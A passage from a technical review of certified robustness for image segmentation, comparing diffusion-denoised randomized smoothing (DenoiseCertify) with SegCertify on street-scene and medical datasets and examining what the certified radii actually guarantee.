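The denoiser raises accuracy in all 18 comparisons, by an average of 26 points. The gains on Cityscapes at quarter scale are 44, 50 and 28 points. With 100 images per dataset, sampling error could easily explain a difference of a point or two, but not gains this large.

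The comparison starts from a network that has failed almost completely. At quarter scale and σ = 1.0, the ordinary HRNet without the denoiser abstained on only 6% of Cityscapes pixels, but its accuracy was 18% and its mIoU was 0.01. A network that gave every pixel the same label and was right for 18% of them would score about the same, because that class would have an IoU of 0.18 and the other 18 classes would have zero, for a mean of about 0.01.

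The experiment shows that the diffusion model can make an off-the-shelf network usable under smoothing. This comparison is the relevant one for someone who has a published network but cannot retrain it. Someone who can train on noisy images needs a different comparison, because they would not choose to smooth the ordinary HRNet without first preparing it for noise.

### The cost of a small denoiser

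Shrinking a full-size Cityscapes image to 256 by 256 pixels divides its height by four and its width by eight, which leaves one pixel for every 32. A traffic sign 20 pixels wide becomes two or three pixels wide. Enlarging the denoised image cannot restore the lost detail. The unequal scaling also makes cars and people unusually narrow in the diffusion model's input.

This explains why the ordinary HRNet does better with small inputs on Cityscapes. At σ = 0.25, its accuracy on denoised images is 58% at full scale, 74% at half scale and 78% at quarter scale. A quarter-scale image has 256 by 512 pixels, close to what the diffusion model produces, so the network receives a reasonably sharp image. At full scale, it receives the same information stretched over 32 times as many pixels as the diffusion model produces. On Pascal Context, half scale is best. The input is then 240 by 240 pixels, again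 close to the size of the denoised image.

Resizing explains only part of the loss. Without noise or denoising, the ordinary HRNet labels 93% of Cityscapes pixels correctly at quarter scale, with an mIoU of 0.60, according to Fischer and colleagues. With noise at σ = 0.25, denoising and certification, it reaches 78%, with an mIoU of 0.41. The extra halving of the width may explain some of the remaining 15-point loss in accuracy, but the noise and the voting probably account for most of it.

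The ViT-Adapter's results without noise support the same conclusion. Laousy and colleagues list an accuracy of 94% and an mIoU of 0.67 on Cityscapes at σ = 0, while the ordinary HRNet, a smaller network, reaches 97% and 0.81 on full-size images. The ViT-Adapter's images seem to have gone through the diffusion model even at σ = 0, because the figures differ between one-shot and multi-step denoising. If so, much of the gap in mIoU may come from passing street scenes through the diffusion model at 256-pixel resolution.

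Laousy and colleagues call the resizing the main limitation of their method, and suggest training diffusion models at higher resolutions or using a denoiser that can also enlarge its output. Another option, which they did not try, would be to cut the full-size image into tiles. A Cityscapes image would need 32 tiles of 256 by 256 pixels. The theorem would still hold, since it applies to any base model, but the diffusion model would have to run 32 times per noisy copy instead of once, and each tile would show only a small part of the scene.

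### One call or 258

In classification, one-shot denoising mostly gave better certificates than a full multi-step reverse process. Laousy and colleagues tested whether this also holds for segmentation, using the ViT-Adapter at full scale. The table gives certified accuracy and mIoU.

| σ | Cityscapes, one-shot | Cityscapes, multi-step | Pascal Context, one-shot | Pascal Context, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
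| 0.25 | 77%, 0.41 | 70%, 0.27 | 67%, 0.48 | 61%, 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 65%, 0.28 | 52%, 0.15 | 54%, 0.32 | 46%, 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 47%, 0.15 | 29%, 0.06 | 28%, 0.15 | 14%, 0.07 |

One-shot denoising is better than multi-step denoising in every case, and its advantage grows with the noise. This holds even though multi-step denoising produces sharper images, which might have helped the network find boundaries.

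Multi-step denoising seems to lower accuracy mainly by making the votes disagree, which leads to more abstentions. On Cityscapes at σ = 0.5, it lowers accuracy by 13 points and raises abstention by 14. At σ = 1.0 the figures are 18 and 20, and on Pascal Context the two changes are within a point of each other. The denoiser fills in random details that differ between noisy copies, so the same region may be a shelf in one copy and a wall in another.

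In one example from Pascal Context, multi-step denoising at σ = 1.0 removed a flower pot and a person reading, and changed the shape of the furniture. Laousy and colleagues write that one-shot denoising keeps all the information in this image, and it may look that way. But it cannot do so across the whole dataset, because certified accuracy falls from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 28% at σ = 1.0.

Multi-step denoising is also far slower. At σ = 1.0 it calls the diffusion model 258 times for each noisy copy, or about 28,000 times for the 110 copies needed for one certificate. With one-shot denoising, the whole procedure took 131 seconds for a full-size Cityscapes image with HRNet, compared with 93 seconds for SegCertify.

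### Where the 21 points come from

The headline figure of 21.7 points is the mean difference in certified accuracy between DenoiseCertify with the ViT-Adapter and SegCertify with the noise-trained HRNet, across three noise levels on each of two datasets. The differences are −11, +31 and +41 points on Cityscapes, and +12, +37 and +20 on Pascal Context.

DenoiseCertify uses both a denoiser and a different segmentation network, so this comparison mixes their effects. The published results are enough to separate these effects roughly. The next table averages certified accuracy over the same six cases, with every network at full scale.

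| Pipeline | Mean certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| SegCertify, noise-trained HRNet | 35% |
| Denoiser with ordinary HRNet | 36% |
| Denoiser with noise-trained HRNet | 44% |
| Denoiser with ViT-Adapter | 56% |

Adding the denoiser to the noise-trained HRNet gains 9.5 points on average, less than half of the headline figure. The mean mIoU rises by only about 0.01, compared with 0.15 for the ViT-Adapter. Using the denoiser with the ordinary HRNet, instead of noise training, gains 1.5 points on average. Replacing the ordinary HRNet with the ViT-Adapter, while keeping the same denoiser, then adds about 20 points.

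The denoiser may still matter, because the ViT-Adapter was trained only on ordinary images and the denoiser lets it work under smoothing without retraining. In classification, too, much of the gain from diffusion came from strong classifiers. Laousy and colleagues cite earlier findings that vision transformers are more robust, so the ViT-Adapter might tolerate some noise by itself, but they did not report its performance under smoothing without the denoiser. Without that result, we can't tell how much of its 56% depends on the diffusion model.

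The table also contains a result that fits poorly with the case for off-the-shelf networks. On denoised images, the noise-trained HRNet beats the ordinary one by 8 points on average, and by 12 or 13 points at every noise level on Cityscapes. Training on noise apparently still helps after the noise has been removed, perhaps because a network that has learned to work without fine detail is better at segmenting blurred images. The advantage might disappear at smaller input scales, where Laousy and colleagues tested only the ordinary HRNet.

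### SegCertify at its best scale

The baseline matters even more than the choice of network. Four of the six comparisons run SegCertify on full-size images at σ = 0.5 or 1.0, which is two or four times the noise used to train its HRNet. SegCertify performs poorly under these conditions, with 34% accuracy on Cityscapes at σ = 0.5.

Fischer and colleagues had already published a simple remedy. Running the same network at half scale raises accuracy at σ = 0.5 to 86%, with the same radius of 0.34. DenoiseCertify's 65% is 31 points above the full-scale baseline but 21 points below the half-scale one.

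The remedy works less well on Pascal Context. Half-scale SegCertify reaches 36% at σ = 0.5, while DenoiseCertify with the ViT-Adapter reaches 54%. The next table compares each method's best published accuracy at any scale, with τ = 0.75 and 100 copies for both.

| σ | Cityscapes, SegCertify | Cityscapes, DenoiseCertify | Pascal Context, SegCertify | Pascal Context, DenoiseCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
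| 0.25 | 88%, 0.59 | 78%, 0.41 | 55%, 0.22 | 67%, 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 86%, 0.54 | 68%, 0.29 | 36%, 0.10 | 54%, 0.32 |

Averaged over these four cases, the methods differ by less than one point. Against the full-scale baseline, DenoiseCertify leads by an average of 17 points on the same cases. Choosing the best scale on the test images inflates both methods' scores a little, but hardly enough to change this comparison.

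There is no half-scale SegCertify result at σ = 1.0, but a user who wants a radius of 0.67 doesn't need σ that high, because raising τ also increases the radius. With σ = 0.5, τ = 0.95, half-scale images and 500 copies, SegCertify has a radius of 0.82 and an accuracy of 82% on Cityscapes and 30% on Pascal Context. At the smaller radius of 0.67, DenoiseCertify's accuracy is 47% on Cityscapes and 28% on Pascal Context, though its mIoU on Pascal Context is higher than SegCertify's (0.15 compared with 0.09).

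A higher threshold also narrows the gap on Pascal Context at the middle radius. SegCertify reaches 51% at a radius of 0.42, using three-quarter scale, σ = 0.33, τ = 0.90 and 300 copies, which is close to DenoiseCertify's 54% at 0.34. But this comparison is unfair to DenoiseCertify, because Laousy and colleagues report results only for τ = 0.75 and 100 copies. At σ = 0.25, DenoiseCertify has an accuracy of 67% on Pascal Context, and with τ = 0.90 and more copies it might keep most of that at a radius of 0.32.

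### Why the two datasets disagree

Some of DenoiseCertify's lead on Pascal Context comes from the ViT-Adapter, so the effect of denoising is clearer when both methods use HRNet. One method trains HRNet on noisy images, and the other denoises the images and gives them to an ordinary HRNet. Across three input scales and two noise levels, noise training is more accurate in five of six cases on Cityscapes, but denoising is more accurate in five of six on Pascal Context. At half scale and σ = 0.5, for example, noise training leads by 86% to 60% on Cityscapes, and denoising leads by 43% to 36% on Pascal Context.

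The 256-pixel limit probably explains part of this. Shrinking a 480 by 480 image from Pascal Context leaves one pixel for every 3.5 in the original, compared with one for every 32 on Cityscapes. Noise training is also much more damaging on Pascal Context, where it lowers HRNet's accuracy on clean images from 77% to 53%, so there is more to gain by avoiding it. And the varied photographs in Pascal Context may look more like the ImageNet pictures the diffusion model learned from. The experiments don't separate these explanations, but if the first is right, a higher-resolution denoiser should help most on street scenes.

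With HRNet, the gains on Pascal Context are modest. With each approach at its best scale, denoising leads by 56% to 55% at σ = 0.25 and by 43% to 36% at σ = 0.5. The ViT-Adapter raises the denoised figures by another 11 points at both values of σ, and at σ = 0.25 it raises mIoU from 0.23 to 0.48. This is higher than the ordinary HRNet's 0.42 on clean images without a certificate, although abstaining on difficult pixels also raises mIoU.

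The noise-trained HRNet works well near σ = 0.25, but a user who wanted a much higher noise level might have to train another network, a disadvantage these figures don't capture. A single diffusion model covers every noise level because its ordinary training includes them all. The fairest baseline at σ = 0.5 and 1.0 would be an HRNet trained at each of those levels, but neither group has published one.

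### Which image does the certificate cover?

All these comparisons assume that a radius of 0.34 means the same thing for both methods. For SegCertify, it is the norm of a perturbation to the full-size image, because the method adds noise before any resizing. The pseudocode for DenoiseCertify adds noise to the image, rescales the pixel values and calls the denoiser, but it doesn't show when the image is shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels. Laousy and colleagues say that they "always perform the certification on the original size of the image". In context, this may just mean that they count the votes at full size, which they could do whether they add the noise before or after shrinking the image.

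If the noise is added before the image is shrunk, which is the most literal reading of the pseudocode, then shrinking is part of the base model and the certificate is valid for the full-size image at the stated radius. But shrinking also removes noise. If each small pixel is the average of 32 large ones, noise at σ = 0.5 falls to about 0.09 before it reaches the diffusion model, which is still set for 0.5. The model would probably smooth away real detail along with the noise. Setting it for the reduced noise level could prevent this. Some resizing methods use only a few neighbouring pixels and would leave more of the noise in place.

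If the shrinking comes first, the noise reaches the diffusion model at full strength and the matching is right. The theorem and the stated radius then apply to the 256 by 256 image. Averaging 32 pixels into one reduces the norm of any perturbation by a factor of at least √32, or about 5.7, so an attacker who alters the full-size image would need a perturbation at least 5.7 times as large to reach the same radius. A published radius of 0.34 would guarantee 1.91 on a full-size Cityscapes image, so the published radius would understate the paper's results. On a 480 by 480 image from Pascal Context, the factor would be about 1.9.

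### Which pixel values does σ refer to?

The same uncertainty affects the noise level. SegCertify's radii are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, but the diffusion model uses a scale from −1 to 1, on which the same radius is twice as large.

The number of diffusion steps suggests that σ either refers to the diffusion model's own pixel range or was not converted to it. Laousy and colleagues report that multi-step denoising at σ = 1.0 takes 258 steps, with a linear schedule of 1,000. Under the usual settings for such a schedule, about half of the signal variance remains at step 258 (a = 0.50), which is correct for σ = 1.0 in the model's own range. If σ referred to pixels from 0 to 1 and had been converted, a would be 0.20 and the process would start at about step 400.

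If σ refers to the wider range, the published radii must be halved before they can be compared with SegCertify's. Otherwise, σ refers to the range from 0 to 1 and the step was chosen without the conversion. The radii are then right, but the step is set for only half the noise the diffusion model would receive without any shrinking. The table shows what a published radius of 0.34 could mean for a full-size Cityscapes image with pixel values from 0 to 1.

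| | σ refers to 0 to 1 | σ refers to −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise before shrinking | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Noise after shrinking by averaging | 1.91 | 0.95 |

The possible radii differ by a factor of eleven, and how DenoiseCertify compares with earlier methods depends on which is correct. If the true radius is 0.17, DenoiseCertify's 54% on Pascal Context at σ = 0.5 should be compared with SegCertify's 55%, and its lead in accuracy disappears. If the radius is 1.91, DenoiseCertify certifies 68% of Cityscapes pixels at more than twice the largest radius that Fischer and colleagues report for that dataset. The top row fits the pseudocode better, but neither the pseudocode nor the step count rules out the bottom row.

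Anyone who reimplements the method should also follow the pseudocode instead of the formula in the paper's text. The text multiplies the added noise by 1 − a, while the pseudocode multiplies it by √a. At σ = 0.5, the noise in the diffusion model's input should have a standard deviation of 0.45. The pseudocode produces this, but the text's formula would give 0.10.

### Work since 2023

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of DenoiseCertify on ordinary scenes, or a later method that combines a diffusion model with certified segmentation of them. The only other published method of this kind is also from 2023 and segments medical images. The evidence for ordinary scenes therefore comes from one set of experiments on 200 images, with one diffusion model.

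Research on classification suggests one way to improve the method. Hedayatnia and colleagues raised certified accuracy by training the classifier on difficult denoised images, but they did not test this on segmentation. Laousy and colleagues had proposed a similar approach in 2023, adversarially training either the segmentation network or the diffusion model, but warned that it would require a lot of computation.

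A first step that needs less compute would be to fine-tune a segmentation network on ordinary denoised images, without an attack. The noise-trained HRNet's advantage on denoised images suggests that segmentation networks benefit from seeing degraded images in training, and a network trained on the denoiser's output might benefit more.

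## Does diffusion denoising work on medical images?

A diffusion model trained on everyday photographs can remove enough noise from chest X-rays for a segmentation network to find the lungs and heart. It helps much less with thin bones or with polyps in colonoscopy images. Most of the evidence comes from one study. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applied DenoiseCertify's approach to five public datasets. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues describe it as the first work on certified segmentation in medical imaging.

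Three of the datasets contain chest X-rays. JSRT has 247 images with outlines of the lungs, heart and clavicles (collarbones). Montgomery and Shenzhen have 138 and 662 images, with outlines of the lungs only. Of the other two, one has 2,694 close-up images of skin lesions and the other has 612 colonoscopy images. Laousy and colleagues tested on 20% of each dataset, which is only about 50 X-rays from JSRT and 28 from Montgomery. With so few images, differences of one or two hundredths in the scores mean little.

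They trained three segmentation networks (U-Net, ResUNet++ and DeeplabV2) without noise for use with the denoiser, and trained the same three with noise at σ = 0.25 for SegCertify. The diffusion model and certification settings were the same as for street scenes, so the stated radii are again 0.17, 0.34 and 0.67 for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The diffusion model's 256-pixel limit matters less here because the segmentation networks take X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels. Shrinking these to fit keeps one pixel in four, compared with one in 32 on Cityscapes.

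### Why the transfer was uncertain

A denoiser fills in what the noise hides using what it learned from its training images. Photographs mostly show opaque objects in colour, one in front of another, while X-rays show overlapping, translucent structures in shades of grey, often with low contrast. A faint pale band could be a reflection in a photograph but a bone in an X-ray.

Other models trained on photographs have transferred unevenly to medical images. *A Survey on Trustworthiness in Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a test of Segment Anything on 16 types of medical image. The model's performance varied so much between types that the testers judged it unreliable for medical images.

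There was also reason to hope that a denoiser trained on photographs would work on X-rays at low noise levels, where it can rely on regularities common to both, such as neighbouring pixels having similar values and edges being continuous. At high noise levels it depends more on what it has learned about how particular objects look, so the mismatch between X-rays and photographs should matter more.

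### Large and small structures

The table gives certified Dice scores with the denoiser. Each cell lists the scores at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

| Network | Lungs, JSRT | Lungs, Montgomery | Lungs, Shenzhen | Heart, JSRT | Clavicles, JSRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.94, 0.90, 0.87 | 0.93, 0.89, 0.88 | 0.95, 0.93, 0.89 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.84 | 0.75, 0.61, 0.23 |
| ResUNet++ | 0.95, 0.94, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.94, 0.89 | 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.91, 0.87 | 0.78, 0.63, 0.28 |
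| DeeplabV2 | 0.94, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.93, 0.91, 0.85 | 0.80, 0.34, 0.04 | 0.91, 0.87, 0.83 | 0.85, 0.63, 0.20 |

With ResUNet++, the lung score on JSRT falls only from 0.95 to 0.90 as the noise quadruples, while the clavicle score falls from 0.78 to 0.28. All three networks segment the clavicles poorly at σ = 1.0, which suggests that the denoised images no longer show them clearly.

DeeplabV2 fails on the Shenzhen X-rays for a different reason. ResUNet++ still reaches 0.90 there at σ = 1.0 with the same denoiser, so the denoised images must contain the outlines of the lungs. DeeplabV2 can't segment the lungs from these images, even though it performs well on the other two X-ray datasets. Laousy and colleagues write that their method keeps good results with all three networks, but this result is an exception. A developer can't assume that a network that works on clean images will also work on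 denoised ones.

### Comparison with SegCertify

The next table compares SegCertify with denoising, using ResUNet++ for both. It again lists certified Dice at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

| Structure | SegCertify | With denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs (JSRT) | 0.96, 0.89, 0.07 | 0.95, 0.94, 0.90 |
| Heart (JSRT) | 0.93, 0.85, 0.02 | 0.93, 0.91, 0.87 |
| Clavicles (JSRT) | 0.83, 0.58, 0.00 | 0.78, 0.63, 0.28 |
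| Skin lesions | 0.79, 0.41, 0.00 | 0.85, 0.83, 0.77 |
| Polyps | 0.63, 0.15, 0.00 | 0.65, 0.45, 0.26 |

SegCertify fails on every structure at σ = 1.0, but the comparison has the same weaknesses as the one on street scenes. The networks ran on images with four times the noise level used in training, and the main results use a single image size.

The only reported noise level that suits both methods is σ = 0.25. At that level, denoising scores higher on skin lesions and slightly higher on polyps, SegCertify scores higher on clavicles, and the two are about equal on lungs and hearts. Laousy and colleagues conclude that their method has the highest certified scores on all five datasets, but their JSRT scores at σ = 0.25 don't support this.

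The denoiser helps most with skin lesion images when results are averaged over the three noise levels. These images are in colour and usually show one large patch near the centre, which probably makes them easier to denoise and segment.

The polyp scores suggest that the model finds some polyps well and misses others entirely. At σ = 1.0, the IoU is 0.23 and the Dice score is 0.26. An IoU of 0.23 on every image would give a Dice score of 0.37, but an IoU of 0.77 on 30% of the images and zero on the rest would match both published averages. The same calculation at σ = 0.25 gives an IoU of about 0.75 on 76% of the images. If the study averaged both scores over images, more noise mainly makes the model miss more polyps, while its outlines of the polyps it finds stay about as good.

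### Why thin structures disappear

A denoiser recovers a structure from noise by, in effect, averaging over many pixels. Averaging n pixels reduces the noise from σ to σ/√n. Suppose a structure is brighter than its surroundings by 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, and σ is 1.0. If the structure covers 10,000 pixels, the remaining noise is 0.01 and the structure stands out clearly. If it covers only 25 pixels, the remaining noise is 0.2, twice the contrast, and the structure is lost. Edges are also hard to locate, because only the pixels near an edge carry information about its position.

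Misplacing an edge by a few pixels matters far more for a narrow structure. If the network labels the same margin on every side as background, a rectangular clavicle of 12 by 120 pixels loses a much larger share of its area than a rectangular lung of 120 by 300.

| Width of the lost margin | Dice, lung | Dice, clavicle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 5 pixels | 0.94 | 0.27 |

The scores for these invented shapes are close to the published ones, so similar errors at the edges could explain most of the difference between lungs and clavicles. The clavicle score also falls fastest under SegCertify between σ = 0.25 and 0.5, so the denoiser is not the only cause. But at σ = 0.25, denoising scores 0.05 lower than SegCertify on clavicles and only 0.01 lower on lungs, which fits a loss of fine detail. Laousy and colleagues also observe that abstentions spread around the clavicles, and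 that boundaries around skin lesions may become less sharp after denoising. Abstentions also concentrated at boundaries in street scenes.

### What certified Dice leaves out

Laousy and colleagues calculate the certified Dice score "ignoring the abstain class". This could mean that they remove abstained pixels from both the prediction and the correct outline, or only that they don't count abstention as a class of its own. In the second case, an abstained pixel inside the structure still counts as missed. The two methods can give very different scores.

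In the mask below, a structure fills rows 2 to 5 and columns 2 to 5. The model certifies pixels marked S as the structure and pixels marked B as background, and ? marks pixels where it abstains.

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | B | ? | ? | ? | ? | B |
| 3 | B | ? | S | S | ? | B |
| 4 | B | ? | S | S | ? | B |
| 5 | B | ? | ? | ? | ? | B |
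| 6 | B | B | B | B | B | B |

The structure has 16 pixels, and the model certifies four of them and abstains on the other 12. If we remove the abstained pixels, the prediction and the truth contain the same four pixels, so the Dice score is 1.00. If we count the abstained pixels as missed, the score is 2 × 4 / (4 + 16), or 0.40.

The abstention rate may not show the problem. Here it is 33%, but if the same structure were in a 60 by 60 pixel image with everything else correct, the rate would be 0.3%. With the denoiser and ResUNet++, the abstention rate on JSRT at σ = 0.25 is 5% over the whole image. That could include a large part of the clavicles, which cover only a small area, and the study doesn't give abstention rates for individual structures.

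If the study did remove abstained pixels, the low clavicle scores are more worrying, because abstention could not have caused them and the model must have certified wrong labels. If the model labeled no other pixels as clavicle, a Dice score of 0.28 would mean that it labeled only about 16% of the remaining clavicle pixels correctly and certified the other 84% as something else.

A model that rarely abstains can still certify wrong labels, as on street scenes, although Laousy and colleagues treat a low abstention rate as a sign of a good model. On skin lesions at σ = 1.0, SegCertify abstains on only 1% of pixels but has a Dice score of 0.00, apparently because it certifies nearly the whole image as healthy skin.

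The noise-trained ResUNet++ also scores oddly on lungs, with a Dice score of 0.91 on clean images but 0.96 after certification at σ = 0.25. Dropping difficult pixels could explain the increase, and so could the network's training on noisy images. The clean score may also be wrong, because the table pairs it with an IoU of 0.90, which normally corresponds to a Dice score of about 0.95.

A more informative score would be the share of a structure's true pixels that are both correctly labelled and certified, which is 25% in the mask above. Massena and colleagues' bounds on missed polyp pixels are similar.

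### Could a denoiser remove a lesion?

One-shot denoising averages over possible images, so it could make a lesion fade. Suppose heavy noise hides a small spot in a lung, and 20% of the plausible clean images have a spot there. The average then shows the spot at a fifth of its normal contrast. A network trained on clear images would probably miss it on nearly every noisy copy, and the smoothed model would certify the area as normal.

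Multi-step denoising could instead add a spot that looks like a lesion to some copies. Laousy and colleagues warn that it may produce unwanted artifacts, and they found that one-shot denoising worked best. They did not measure how often either method removes a real lesion or adds a false one. The JSRT X-rays would suit such a test because some show lung nodules and others don't, but the study used them only to segment lungs, hearts and clavicles.

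### Does a denoiser need medical training?

Laousy and colleagues also trained three U-Net denoisers on JSRT, one for each noise level, and report that the diffusion model outperformed them. This is good evidence that denoising learned from photographs transfers to X-rays. But the U-Nets were trained on only about 170 images, so the result doesn't show how a large diffusion model trained on X-rays would compare.

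Results from medical classification are mixed. *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) compared a custom-trained denoiser with an off-the-shelf diffusion model. The table gives the share of images each method correctly classified and certified at four radii.

| Images | Denoiser | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID chest X-rays | Custom | 55% | 48% | 46% | 36% |
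| | Diffusion | 37% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| Pneumonia chest X-rays | Custom | 28% | 21% | 9% | 2% |
| | Diffusion | 40% | 28% | 12% | 1% |
| Colon tissue slides | Custom | 48% | 39% | 31% | 26% |
| | Diffusion | 57% | 49% | 41% | 34% |

The custom denoiser's large lead on the COVID images may be weak evidence of better denoising. The task has only two classes, and at radii of 0.25 and above, the custom method classifies just 50% of images correctly even without an attack. A model that gave every image the same label would have very stable certificates, and it would be about as accurate if the classes were equally common. One reviewer also complained that the paper lacked details of how the researchers had implemented both denoisers. The researchers replied that they had used the same underlying classifier throughout.

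PromptSmooth adapts a medical model that matches images with text, without using a denoiser. It adjusts the text prompts to make the model more accurate on noisy images. It certifies 73% of the colon slides at a radius of 0.75, more than twice the diffusion method's 34%. On the pneumonia X-rays, it certifies about a third of images at radii of 0.5 and 0.75, which is close to chance for three equally common classes. Hussein and colleagues argue that training a diffusion model on medical images would require a lot of data and computation.

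### Certified medical segmentation since 2023

Little work has followed. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) names only two earlier works in its review of certification in medical imaging, PromptSmooth and the 2023 segmentation study. Its own method applies to classifiers, and aims to limit how far an attack can separate a model's confidence from its actual accuracy. The method uses the gradient at the original image to estimate how quickly the confidence can change, but the gradient may be steeper nearby, so the limit is not a strict guarantee. In tests with vision transformers on data similar to the calibration images, the limit held for 90% to 99% of the groups of predictions.

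*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* also tests its conformal method, which their review omits, on medical segmentation. It uses a U-Net with 14.8 million parameters to segment lungs in 512 by 512 X-rays, and a smaller one for OCTA-500, a collection of eye scans. Verification took an average of 5.6 minutes for the X-rays and 9.8 minutes for the eye scans. As on street scenes, the guarantee covers only randomly drawn perturbations.

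## How much protection do the certified radii give, and at what cost?

The certified radii for full-size street scenes are smaller than changes that nobody would notice. A Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million values, so changing each by one grey level out of 255 gives an l2 norm of 9.8. This is 58 times SegCertify's usual radius of 0.17, and 15 times the 0.67 that DenoiseCertify reports at its highest noise level.

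An attacker can also concentrate the same budget in a small region. The table shows how many grey levels every value in a region can change by without exceeding each radius.

| Region | R = 0.17 | R = 0.34 | R = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 8 by 8 pixels | 3.1 | 6.3 | 12 |
| 100 by 100 pixels | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Full Cityscapes image | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Image files usually store whole grey levels, which restricts the attacker further. Within a radius of 0.17, an attacker can change at most about 1,900 values, or 0.03% of the image, by one level each. Saving the file would erase a perturbation of that size spread evenly over the image. Rounding a full-size image to whole levels typically changes it by a norm of about 2.8, so a certificate for an unrounded image doesn't cover the rounded version.

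A given radius allows somewhat larger changes per value on smaller images. Even on a 480 by 480 image from Pascal Context, though, changing every value by one grey level has a norm of 3.3, 19 times the radius of 0.17. DenoiseCertify's radii may be larger than stated, depending on when the method shrinks the image. Even on the most favourable reading, its largest radius on Cityscapes would be 3.8, equivalent to changing every value by 0.4 grey levels.

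### Comparison with published attacks

Attacks on segmentation networks are often allowed to change each value by up to eight grey levels. A perturbation that changed every value in a Cityscapes image by eight levels would have an l2 norm of 79, about 460 times the certified radius of 0.17. The ALMA prox attack, which searches for the smallest damaging perturbation, needed a median of only 0.24 grey levels. If it changed every value of a full-size image by that much, the norm would be 2.4, still 14 times the radius. The true norm may be lower, because the attack limits only the largest change and may change many values by less.

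An attack designed for the l2 norm can do damage with a much smaller perturbation. Fischer and colleagues attacked an ordinary HRNet on a street scene with 100 gradient steps and a maximum norm of 0.16, just under SegCertify's radius of 0.1686. The network's segmentation differed greatly from the correct one, while SegCertify certified most of the scene and abstained mainly where classes meet. This hand-picked example shows that a radius of 0.17 can rule out a real attack, but not how often such attacks succeed.

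The attack keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 but does not round them, so saving the attacked image as an ordinary file might undo the attack. SegCertify's guarantee is therefore most relevant to an attacker who can feed unrounded values directly to the network or who concentrates the change in a small area.

### Why the guarantee doesn't extend to every pixel

A change of up to ε in each of d values has an l2 norm of at most ε√d, so dividing an l2 radius by √d gives a guarantee in the l∞ norm, which most attack research uses. On Cityscapes, an l2 radius of 0.17 becomes an l∞ radius of only 0.017 grey levels. In 2020, several groups investigated whether a different kind of noise could give better l∞ guarantees.

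Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, assume that the guarantee must hold for every possible base model whose leading class is ahead by a given margin. If any test could reliably tell noisy copies of the original image from noisy copies of the attacked image, some base model could use that test to label them differently. The noise therefore has to hide every perturbation the attacker is allowed to make.

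In the l∞ norm, these perturbations can be as long as ε√d, and at least d/2 of the long ones are mutually perpendicular, so strong noise in a few directions is not enough. Blum and colleagues prove that the noise variance must grow in proportion to d for 99% of the values. In the l2 norm, the longest perturbation has length ε however many pixels there are, so a constant amount of noise per value is enough.

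Certifying Cityscapes images against a change of one grey level everywhere, using Gaussian noise and a 75% vote share, would require σ = 14.6 on pixel values that range from 0 to 1. Any other noise with the same lead in votes would need an average strength of at least 0.49, or 3.9 for eight grey levels. This bound is well below the Gaussian figure because the proof uses a loose constant, but both grow at the same rate as images get larger.

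*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each value. The proof uses a base model that sums the values in the image and compares the total with a cut-off. The noise shifts this total by about σ√d, because many of the random changes cancel out. An attacker who raises every value by ε shifts it by εd, so an ε of roughly σ/√d is enough to change the label.

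Their bound is tighter than that of Blum and colleagues in this case. When the top class gets 75% of the votes and the runner-up gets 25%, no independent noise of the same strength can certify an l∞ radius more than 2.1 times the Gaussian one. On Cityscapes at σ = 0.25, that limit would be less than 0.04 grey levels.

Kumar and colleagues point out that l2 radii do not have to shrink as images get larger, but they do shrink if each value receives uniform noise instead of Gaussian noise. For Cityscapes at σ = 0.25, the l2 radius could then be no larger than 0.00035. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) looks for the best noise shape for a given set of attacks. Its theorem identifies the optimal shape for inputs with a vote share near one half, but doesn't cover inputs with a clear majority.

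These results don't rule out useful l2 radii. They set a minimum noise level for a certificate without limiting how accurate a network can be at that level. Cohen and colleagues point out that averaging neighbouring pixels removes some of the noise. But reducing σ from 14.6 to 0.25 would require averaging blocks of about 58 by 58 pixels, which would shrink a Cityscapes image to only 18 by 35 pixels. A network might still find the road and the sky there, but it would have little chance of finding a pedestrian.

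### Does denoising get around these limits?

These limits still apply with denoising because the denoiser is part of the base model, although Laousy and colleagues suggest that denoising eases them. The denoiser can, however, add prior knowledge about images. A small example shows when this helps.

Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 4 by 10 pixels and differs from the road behind by 0.1 in every color channel. The images with and without the pedestrian are 1.1 apart in l2 norm. If both are equally likely and σ = 0.5, the best possible method can tell which image a noisy copy came from only 86% of the time. At σ = 1.0 this falls to 71%, below SegCertify's usual threshold of 75%. No denoiser can exceed 71% on both images, because the noisy copies don't contain the necessary information.

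Suppose only 1% of such places contain a pedestrian. The method that makes the fewest errors overall then needs stronger evidence before it chooses "pedestrian". At σ = 0.5, it labels empty road correctly in 99.9% of noisy copies, but a real pedestrian in only 16%. It labels the pedestrian "road" in the other 84%, so with enough copies SegCertify would certify "road" where the pedestrian is standing.

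Prior knowledge therefore improves average accuracy partly at the expense of small, rare objects. This fits the results for the noise-trained HRNet, where the denoiser raised mean certified accuracy but hardly changed mean mIoU. The denoiser's low resolution could have had the same effect, so these results don't establish the cause. Denoising helps much more when the segmentation network wasn't trained on noisy images, because much of the useful information is still in the image but the network can't use it.

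### Running times

The next table lists published times for certifying one Cityscapes image, along with the time for an ordinary prediction.

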